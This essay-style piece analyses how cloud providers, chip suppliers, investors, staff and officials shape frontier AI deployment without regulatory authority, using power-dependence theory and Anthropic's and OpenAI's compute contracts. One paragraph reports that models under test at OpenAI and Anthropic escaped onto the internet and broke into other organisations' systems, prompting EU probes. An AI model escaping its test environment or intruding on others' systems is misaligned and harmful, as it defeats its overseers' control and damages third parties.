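# Influence over AI deployment beyond formal regulatory authority

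## What counts as influence without regulatory authority

Influence over AI deployment beyond formal regulatory authority is the effect that people and organisations have, without using a legal power to regulate, on whether, when and to whom developers make AI models available. Cloud companies, chip suppliers, investors, evaluators, standards bodies and a developer's own staff can all have this influence. Governments can too, when they buy AI, persuade or pressure others instead of making rules. The subject matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because few organisations can build them. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, argues that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." It reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024,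 up from 60 percent a year earlier.

That line is a little too simple. An investor who cannot train a model can still affect what happens to one, and so can a president who has plenty of authority but makes a phone call instead of using it.

### Authority, influence, leverage and deployment

Formal regulatory authority is a public body's legal power to make binding rules for others and punish breaches. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has this authority over general-purpose AI models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, does not have it, even over developers that depend on its chips.

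An actor influences a decision when the decision would have been different without that actor's conduct or expected conduct. Expected conduct counts because a developer may drop a feature it guesses its largest customer would object to, and the customer may never hear that the feature existed. Leverage is the means of influence, which is something an actor can give, withhold or threaten that another actor needs. An actor can have leverage without using it to influence decisions. For example, an investor may hold money that a developer badly needs and never alter any of the developer's launches.

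Deployment is making a model available for use. People tend to speak of it as one event, the launch, but it contains at least seven decisions:

- release: whether anyone outside the developer gets the model at all;
- timing: on what date, and after how much testing;
- users: the general public, paying businesses, or a small vetted group;
- permitted uses: what the terms of service allow and forbid;
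- safeguards: which requests the model refuses, and who monitors the rest;
- hosting: whose computers run the model, or whether the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run it;
- withdrawal: when access ends, and for whom.

A cloud provider that refuses to host a model affects where the model is hosted. But if a rival agrees to host it the same week, the release date and the users may not change.

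### Three accounts of power

The test of what would otherwise have happened comes from political science. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do." In his example, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over the drivers when he orders traffic that normally goes straight ahead to turn, and it turns.

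Dahl then put a number on it. Let *w* be something A does and *x* the response A is after. The amount of A's power is

M = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*)

His example was a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. For an AI example with invented figures, suppose a cloud provider says it will not host a developer's new model until the developer adds monitoring for misuse. If that raises the chance of monitoring from 0.2 to 0.7, M is 0.5. If the developer had already settled on monitoring, M is zero, even if the provider later claims credit in public. M can also be negative. If a minister publicly demands a delay and this only makes the developer hurry, the minister has negative power over the developer.

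Dahl divided A's power over B into its base (the resources A can exploit), its means (the promises or threats A makes using those resources), its scope (which of B's actions change in response) and its amount. The base is roughly what leverage means here, and Dahl called it inert until somebody exploits it. He also set two conditions that sound trivial but matter in practice. A's act must come before B's response, and some connection must exist between them. In his example, a company president appears to have power over his top officials because they obey every new policy he announces, until somebody discovers that the head of sales had suggested each one to him first.

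*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that researchers who study only open disputes will miss those that never come into the open. Its example came from Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. The mayor was skilled at estimating what a citizens' commission would accept, and the commission never vetoed him, so Dahl judged it nearly powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that the mayor "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with." Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) called the wider practice nondecision-making, which they defined as limiting actual decisions to safe issues by shaping a community's values and procedures.

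A recent case from Utah comes close. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The example is imperfect because the bill got a hearing and the letter became public, while in the purest cases there is no letter.

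Steven Lukes added the shaping of preferences in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that A may not need to defeat B, or even keep B's complaint off the agenda, if A has helped shape what B wants. If years of industry talk about a race convince a developer's board that shipping first is the responsible course, nobody has to ask the board to cut a month of testing. This kind of influence is the hardest to establish, because a board that was led to want speed looks the same as one that always wanted it.

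Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl's 1957 concept of power was already broad enough to cover agenda control and the shaping of preferences, so textbooks are wrong to present these accounts, as they often do, as a series in which each corrected a narrower one. He notes that Lukes later admitted the concept was that broad, and he thinks the actual dispute was over how to detect power in a particular city. Baldwin seems right. All three accounts meet the same test of what would otherwise have happened, and they differ in where the researcher should look: at open conflicts, at proposals nobody made, or at the history of a preference. Baldwin also records two revisions that carry over to AI. From 1976 Dahl tied his definition to A's preferences, which made it easier to count cases where B acts before A has said anything. In 2005 Lukes gave up the claim that power always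 harms those subject to it, with seat belts and teaching among his counterexamples. An evaluator who gets a developer to add a safeguard has therefore influenced the developer even if the developer ends up better off.

Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably. Bachrach and Baratz used "power" when someone complies for fear of a sanction and "influence" when someone changes course without being threatened, though they conceded that the two are usually hard to tell apart. For example, a developer that takes its largest investor's advice may respect the investor or fear losing the money, and may not itself know which. A broad definition of "influence" that includes threats suits the study of deployment better, because it can be applied without knowing the developer's motive.

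### The actors, from chip designer to end user

The chain starts with chip designers such as Nvidia, whose designs manufacturers such as TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) turn into hardware. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing power. Developers, also called labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use it to train models. Other businesses build applications on those models, and the end user is the person or company that uses the result. Investors, evaluators, standards bodies and employees are connected to the chain at several points. In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) divide the chain into infrastructure, models and applications, and observe that the largest firms operate in more than one layer. A lab's supplier can therefore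 also be its rival or its distributor. Google supplies Anthropic with cloud services and Google's own AI chips, but also trains its own models and sells applications built on them. Amazon's cloud arm provides OpenAI with training infrastructure and offers OpenAI's open-weight models to its own customers.

### Binding rules at the end of 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskier models to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways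 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

In October the Commission turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings soon, though possibly not until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it has fined neither company.

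The incidents also raise the question of what counts as deployment, since nobody had made those models available to Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to a model still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. If courts accept that reading, a developer could become subject to deployment rules without deciding to deploy anything.

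In the United States, the binding rules written for frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with similar duties plus independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, and the large ones must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first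 violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with the EU's 3 percent, and the share is smaller for larger companies.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. The executive branch has tried to displace state laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The prospects for federal legislation changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and, on 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to a national standard for frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for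 One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, while the redraft would let stricter state laws stand. Passage looks distant. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would come within a year, and an industry representative expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

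These rules leave most of the seven decisions to somebody else. The state laws require developers to disclose information, but not to wait for permission. New York requires a transparency report before or at the time of deployment. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, which affects release and withdrawal there, but it does not set launch dates. On permitted uses, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that an EU ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. Most other limits on use come from the developer's own terms. Developers must document and implement safeguards, but they largely design these themselves. Large developers in New York must explain how they secure their model weights, but they can choose their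 cloud provider. None of these laws requires a developer to release a model or a cloud company to host one.

### A contract, a standard and a telephone call

If a cloud provider's contract forbids a developer to sell hacking tools built on its model and lets the provider cut off service for a breach, the provider has leverage but not regulatory authority. This is true even though a court, which is a public body, will enforce the clause, because the court is holding the developer to its own promise and the clause binds nobody outside the contract. Enforcement does strengthen the provider's leverage. Bachrach and Baratz list among the conditions of power that the threatened party must believe the threat is not idle, and an enforceable contract gives the developer good reason to believe it. The same reasoning applies to a ministry that writes safety terms into a purchase of AI services, because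 it acts as a customer and the seller can refuse the deal.

At the December panel, industry representative Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association suggested that lawmakers define AI audits with the help of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If a legislature did so by citing a voluntary standard in a statute, the duty to pass an audit would rest on formal authority, but the standard's unelected drafters would have influenced what passing involves.

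A telephone call from an official is harder to classify, because the caller has real authority but does not use it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The episode concerned a chief executive rather than a model, but it meets Dahl's conditions unusually well, because the pressure came before the response, the connection was direct, and the board had already stated the opposite intention. It does not prove that the pressure was decisive. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation, which could also have led the directors to reinstate him.

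Trump used no regulatory power over the appointment. But his administration decided which Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and the directors knew it. Bachrach and Baratz would call this power if the directors acted from fear, influence if they acted from respect, and neither if they followed their own commercial judgement. On the broad definition, it was influence if the board would otherwise have kept to its statement of 17 November. The White House letter to Utah was likewise a request made without formal authority, since the White House had no vote in the state senate.

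Influence "beyond formal authority" can therefore still depend on law. The cloud provider's threat is credible because of contract law, a statute can make a committee's text legally binding, and a president's call has influence partly because he could later use his legal powers.

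## How dependence on cloud providers, investors and staff creates leverage

A threat to withhold something works only on someone who needs it. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this point in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom, since someone who dominates one partner may give way to another. He treated power as a property of a relationship, in which one party's power rests on the other's dependence.

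### Emerson's theory and its extension to organisations

B depends on A to the extent that B wants something A can provide and cannot get it elsewhere. In Emerson's terms, B's dependence is directly proportional to B's "motivational investment" in goals that A mediates, and inversely proportional to the availability of those goals outside the relation. He left the exact function to empirical research. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and the central equation is

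P(A over B) = D(B on A)

One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder's dependence on a lender increases with his desire for the house and decreases with the number of other lenders. The cost of the alternatives also matters, so a second lender who charges twice the interest reduces that dependence less than one who offers the same terms. Emerson's theory is about leverage more than influence, because A has power over B even if A never asks for anything, whereas Dahl's measure applies only when A does something and B responds.

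B usually has something A wants too, so a second equation gives B's power over A. Emerson called the difference between the two powers the power advantage and their average the cohesion of the relation. For example, using invented scores out of ten, a developer's dependence on its cloud provider might be 8 and the provider's dependence on the developer 6. The provider then has an advantage of 2, and cohesion is 7. A start-up's dependence on the same provider might be 3, and the provider's dependence on the start-up 1. The provider's advantage is again 2, but cohesion is only 2, so either side could leave without much difficulty.

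Emerson thought that unbalanced relations were unstable, because an advantage invites its holder to use it. He derived four ways of restoring balance when B is the weaker party:

- withdrawal: B comes to want less of what A controls, as when a developer decides to train smaller models;
- extending the network: B finds other sources, for example a second cloud provider;
- giving status: B gives A more reason to value the relation, through prestige or money;
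- coalition: B joins forces with A's other partners, so that A can no longer turn to one of them when another refuses.

Emerson distinguished all four from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. If a lab's managers come to share their cloud provider's view of acceptable use, they will have less to complain about, but the lab will be just as dependent. Emerson reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups would accept them. These experiments give modest support for applying his theory to large companies, which can use contracts to protect themselves from each other.

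Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation's dependence on another rests on how important the resource is, how much discretion the other has over its allocation and use, and how few others control it. Importance depends on both the size of the exchange and how critical the resource is. An office, for example, spends little on electricity but cannot work without it. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, managers respond to dependence by buying the supplier, signing long contracts with it, putting its people on the board or lobbying the government.

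Owning a resource that AI developers need gives a company less leverage if a contract has removed its discretion over who uses it. A cloud company that has promised capacity to a developer until 2036 still owns the machines, but it cannot lawfully give that capacity to someone else before then.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the registration statement that US companies publish before selling shares, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the computing deals named in the filing. The shares in the table below are calculated from the deal amounts. SpaceXAI is the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies, and Broadcom is a chip company that provides Anthropic with leased equipment built on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

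| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Share | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2, excluding interest | 24.5% | Five-year leases | On default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | 18.3% | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least 114.5 | 17.4% | To July 2033 | On Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 16.7% | To April 2036 | On Amazon's uncured material breach |
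| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 6.8% | To May 2033 | On uncured material breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 6.8% | Into 2033 | On breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | 6.3% | Into 2034 | On breach or missed milestones; partly if Lambda fails to lease a site |
| AMD | Over 20 | 3.0% | First capacity in 2027 | On AMD's uncured material breach |

These deals total about $657 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031, which brings Tom's Hardware's total to between $782 billion and $807 billion.

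Other published totals count different things. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives $475 billion, which covers cloud purchases but not chip leases. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft, which listed only six partners and had lower figures for SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Anthropic left its own total blank in October. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, it filled in $895.4 billion on 2 November, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that by 10 November the total was $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

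The contract terms matter more than the totals. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. If it were spending exactly the minimum with Amazon and moved $1 billion of work to another provider, it would pay the new provider and still owe Amazon the $1 billion. Emerson said that any measure of dependence should include the cost of alternatives, which the contract raises here.

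But the same contract gives Amazon a reason not to cut Anthropic off. If Amazon committed a material breach and did not cure it, Anthropic could cancel the rest of the $110 billion commitment. This protection is weaker where a provider's terms of use allow it to suspend a customer, because a permitted suspension is not a breach.

### How concentrated the dependence is

A common index of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the shares:

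H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 with a single supplier and 1/n with n equal suppliers. For the eight suppliers in the table, H is about 0.17, the same as for six equal suppliers. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated when H is above 0.18. Anthropic's purchasing would fall just below that threshold, which seems to understate its dependence on its suppliers.

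One reason is that the index treats Broadcom and Google as unrelated. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs, and the equipment it leases to Anthropic runs on them. Counting the two as one source raises H to 0.25. Counting the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 under that source as well raises H to at least 0.32, equivalent to about three equal suppliers.

The index also adds up contracts of very different lengths. SpaceXAI's fees will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year, while the minimums average roughly $16 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Among the table's five largest suppliers by stated amount, excluding Nscale and Lambda (Broadcom, SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft remain), SpaceXAI accounts for about 36 percent of annual spending and H is 0.27. SpaceXAI, the supplier that can leave soonest, may therefore also be the largest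 by annual spending in 2027.

In other respects the index overstates dependence. A commitment is partly a guarantee of supply, so H can rise when Anthropic signs a contract that makes a cut-off less likely. Anthropic has also built software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that, under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and has partners provide the land, power and buildings. This is Emerson's second balancing operation, but it has limits. Anthropic told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

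Prices show more directly how scarce the alternatives are. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the computing power available to it, and that the short-term capacity it buys to fill gaps usually costs more per unit. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to $5 billion of such purchases.

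### Clouds as sellers and shareholders

The big cloud providers also sell Anthropic's Claude models. A business that already has an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account can buy Claude through it, and the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report on the filing, these sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion. Fees to channel partners, which include the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

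In the filing, Anthropic describes the clouds as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they can see its pricing and commercial terms and might favour their own models. The sales channel also affects who gets access. If Amazon stopped offering Claude, its customers could still buy from Anthropic directly, but they would need a new contract, which in a large company can mean a new security review and a new budget. Some would probably use another model that Amazon offered instead. The 48 percent is therefore the most revenue that the three companies could remove by delisting Claude together, and nobody knows how much of it Anthropic would recover.

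Amazon and Google get few formal rights from their shareholdings in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses a majority of the board. Mint's *Explained* notes that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. After the share sale, Amazon was due to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent, all in non-voting shares, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*.

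Investors have leverage through money they have promised but not yet paid. Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity. Hindustan Times reports that Google has committed $20 billion tied to performance targets, while *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A revenue target gives a developer a reason to release models sooner and to more people, even if the investor never mentions a model. It is unknown whether such a target has changed any of Anthropic's release dates. Investors can also have influence without votes in the company, as Amazon did when it played a part in the 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

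### When the supplier needs the customer

SpaceX appears to depend heavily on Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. On revenue alone, this exit clause seems to give Anthropic leverage over SpaceX.

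On Emerson's second variable, however, SpaceX seems to have the advantage for as long as chips are scarce, though a glut would reverse that. SpaceX's chief financial officer said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. If that is right, SpaceX could quickly lease the same chips to somebody else, while Anthropic would have to replace a very large block of capacity in a tight market. In November, an unconfirmed account of an analysts' meeting suggested that the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Neither side had reported giving notice.

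Amazon's position is different because it could not easily switch what it has built for Anthropic to another customer. Its Rainier data centre campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. Amazon also owns a large stake in the company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that this stake added $12.3 billion to Amazon's reported gains in a single quarter. If Amazon made a decision that badly damaged Anthropic, it would therefore lose a customer, a supplier of popular models and some of the value of its stake. This strong mutual dependence, which Emerson calls high cohesion, makes an outright cut-off unlikely, but Amazon still has leverage. A partner with a lot at stake has more reason to ask for changes, and its smaller requests are easier to grant than to fight.

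Giving suppliers shares resembles Emerson's third operation, in which the weaker party increases the stronger party's interest in the relationship. Anthropic extended the practice when it went public in November. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and the investment arm of TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares in a private placement alongside the public offering. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that suppliers carry risk because they have to build or buy capacity before renting it out. But about 80 percent of the obligations in the September draft were non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which moves much of that risk to Anthropic.

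Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable promise, and many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. This pressure could affect the timing of deployment more than any supplier's request does, because each month of further testing before release costs money for a company with fixed bills and customers who can easily leave.

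The pressure is limited, at least for now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Together, these are almost twice the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, before counting any revenue or the money from the share sale. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model, but it can pay for the later years of the contracts only if sales keep growing.

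### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI, by contrast, has depended mainly on one company. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion of total costs. The 81 percent share alone gives OpenAI an H of at least 0.66, compared with Anthropic's 0.17. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure describes past costs and Anthropic's describes future commitments, but that difference can't explain the whole gap.

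The two companies have since loosened their ties through new contracts. In October 2025 Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI's restructured business, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. An amendment announced in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud, although Azure normally gets them first. Microsoft keeps the licence until 2032, and OpenAI will continue to pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

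The amendment changed the hosting decision most. When Azure had exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft could keep a model out of the cloud market by refusing to host it. Now OpenAI can take the model to one of Microsoft's rivals, so a refusal would mean fewer customers for OpenAI and perhaps a delay. Microsoft has lost its veto over distribution, but it still has other leverage because OpenAI owes it a great deal of money and needs Azure's capacity.

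Microsoft has found alternatives too. It sells Claude, and from November 2026 Anthropic owes it at least $44.9 billion for Azure capacity. By late 2026 Microsoft was supplying both of the leading independent labs, and both labs were selling through several clouds. Emerson predicted something like this when he concluded that power networks "tend to achieve closure." In his example of three children, two who each depend on the same playmate have a reason to make friends with each other. Each company can now threaten to leave more credibly and loses less if another leaves.

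### Staff as a scarce resource

Developers also depend on their staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. That average is a poor measure of any one person's contribution, but a lab that loses an experienced research team cannot hire a temporary replacement, even at a high price.

Staff used this leverage most openly at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Over the following days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had said it would hire them. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

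Two of Emerson's operations were at work. The employees formed a coalition, so the board could not replace them one at a time, and Microsoft gave them somewhere else to go. The only operation left to the board was withdrawal, which meant caring less about keeping the company. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." A board that truly did not mind losing the company would have had no reason to fear the employees' threat to leave, but the directors eventually settled.

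Altman's return was only partly the staff's doing. Investors were also pressing for it, and part of the employees' leverage came from Microsoft, whose offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. The dispute was about who would run the company, and only indirectly about any model's release.

Anthropic's employees have a small formal role. According to thezvi, a special class of shares lets employees other than the founders vote on a limited set of matters, and employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees cannot do this without the founders, so the arrangement adds at least as much to the founders' power as to the employees'.

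The share sale could strengthen or weaken staff leverage. Fortune (2026) expected it to make hundreds of employees millionaires. Employees who have already sold shares can resign over a launch more easily than those waiting for shares to vest. In the longer run, Anthropic's plan to have AI do more of the work of building AI would give the company an alternative to its researchers. If the plan succeeds, the researchers will have less leverage, so they would do better to use it early.

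In July 2026, AI company staff signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Several later developments resemble a response. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic also agreed to let embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, examine its work. In its filing, the company disclosed a month-long pause in training.

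The letter's only demonstrable effect was to make the signatories' view public, so that managers could no longer treat it as private grumbling. The later decisions meet Dahl's condition that the response come after the act, but showing influence also requires evidence of a connection, such as a manager's account of a plan that changed because of the letter. A shared phrase about pacing is weak evidence of one. Security failures are a more obvious explanation for the training pause. Anthropic disclosed the pause alongside failures involving four of its models, and it would probably have paused after those even without the letter.

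The embedded evaluators are a better candidate, because Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its competitors. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and had its own reasons to look careful after a summer of security failures. Anthropic holds that the whole industry must act together to slow development, which would cost far more. OpenAI's directors reversed a decision in 2023 because staff were ready to leave, but Anthropic has not done so.

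## Chip suppliers and the control of bottlenecks

A developer that has a dispute with one cloud provider can switch to another, but the new provider may use the same company's chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that rival AI models can all depend on one supplier of accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. That supplier may have leverage over all their developers without having a contract with any of them.

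### When a supplier is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a position in a supply network whose removal would cut users off within the time that matters to them. A large market share is not enough to create one. Fishman (2026) argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* that a country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly, its targets cannot find substitutes in the short term, and it can hurt them badly with little harm to itself.

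Fishman's counterexample is medical masks, which he concludes were not a chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers met less than 10 percent of demand. When China curbed exports, American shops ran out. But masks were plentiful again by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. His conclusion might not hold for a hospital that ran out in March 2020, because it needed masks within weeks.

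In a simple hypothetical supply network, a lab rents computing power from cloud 1 and cloud 2, which both buy chips from designer A. Designer A has all its chips made by a single foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Designer B then enters the market, uses the same foundry and sells to cloud 2.

| Company that stops supplying | With designer A only | After designer B enters |
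|---|---|---|
| Cloud 1 | The lab uses cloud 2 | The lab uses cloud 2 |
| Designer A | The lab gets no new capacity | The lab gets B's chips through cloud 2 |
| Foundry | The lab gets no new capacity | The lab gets no new capacity |

Suppose an AI lab can buy suitable chips only from designer A. A is a chokepoint until designer B enters the market with a competing chip. If both designers use the same foundry, the foundry remains a chokepoint after B enters, so being able to choose between them does not protect the lab from problems at the foundry.

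The table leaves out quantities. Suppose that users need 100 units of chips a month, of which A supplies 80 and B supplies 20, and that B can raise its monthly output by 5 units each month. If A stops, the monthly shortfall after *t* months is

S(t) = 100 − (20 + 5t)

The shortfall is 80 at first, 50 after six months and zero after sixteen. A is therefore still a chokepoint for a lab that needs chips for a launch next month, but not for one planning a training run in two years.

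### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) used the term "weaponized interdependence" for states' use of such positions against each other. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect where most others already have. Businesses build the hubs to save money, and governments later use them for other purposes. One of their main examples is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

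A state that controls a hub can deny others the use of it or penalise them for using it. This is the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect the information that passes through the hub. This is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else.

The panopticon and chokepoint effects both require a hub that is hard to avoid and a state with physical or legal jurisdiction over it. To use the panopticon effect, the state also needs domestic institutions with the legal power to collect the information, a power that European privacy law restricts. To use the chokepoint effect, it needs institutions that can order an exclusion. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both with bank messages. With the internet, the United States could obtain information from the companies at the hubs but had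 no institutions for cutting other countries off. If several countries share control of the hubs, they have to cooperate to use either effect.

The original theory of weaponized interdependence is about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more broadly, as any "actor" exploiting its place in a network for a bargaining advantage. By this definition, Nvidia could do so without a government. But a chip supplier seems better placed to exclude customers than to watch them. It knows who ordered its chips, but the cloud company that runs them knows much more about who is using them.

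### How concentrated the hardware chain is

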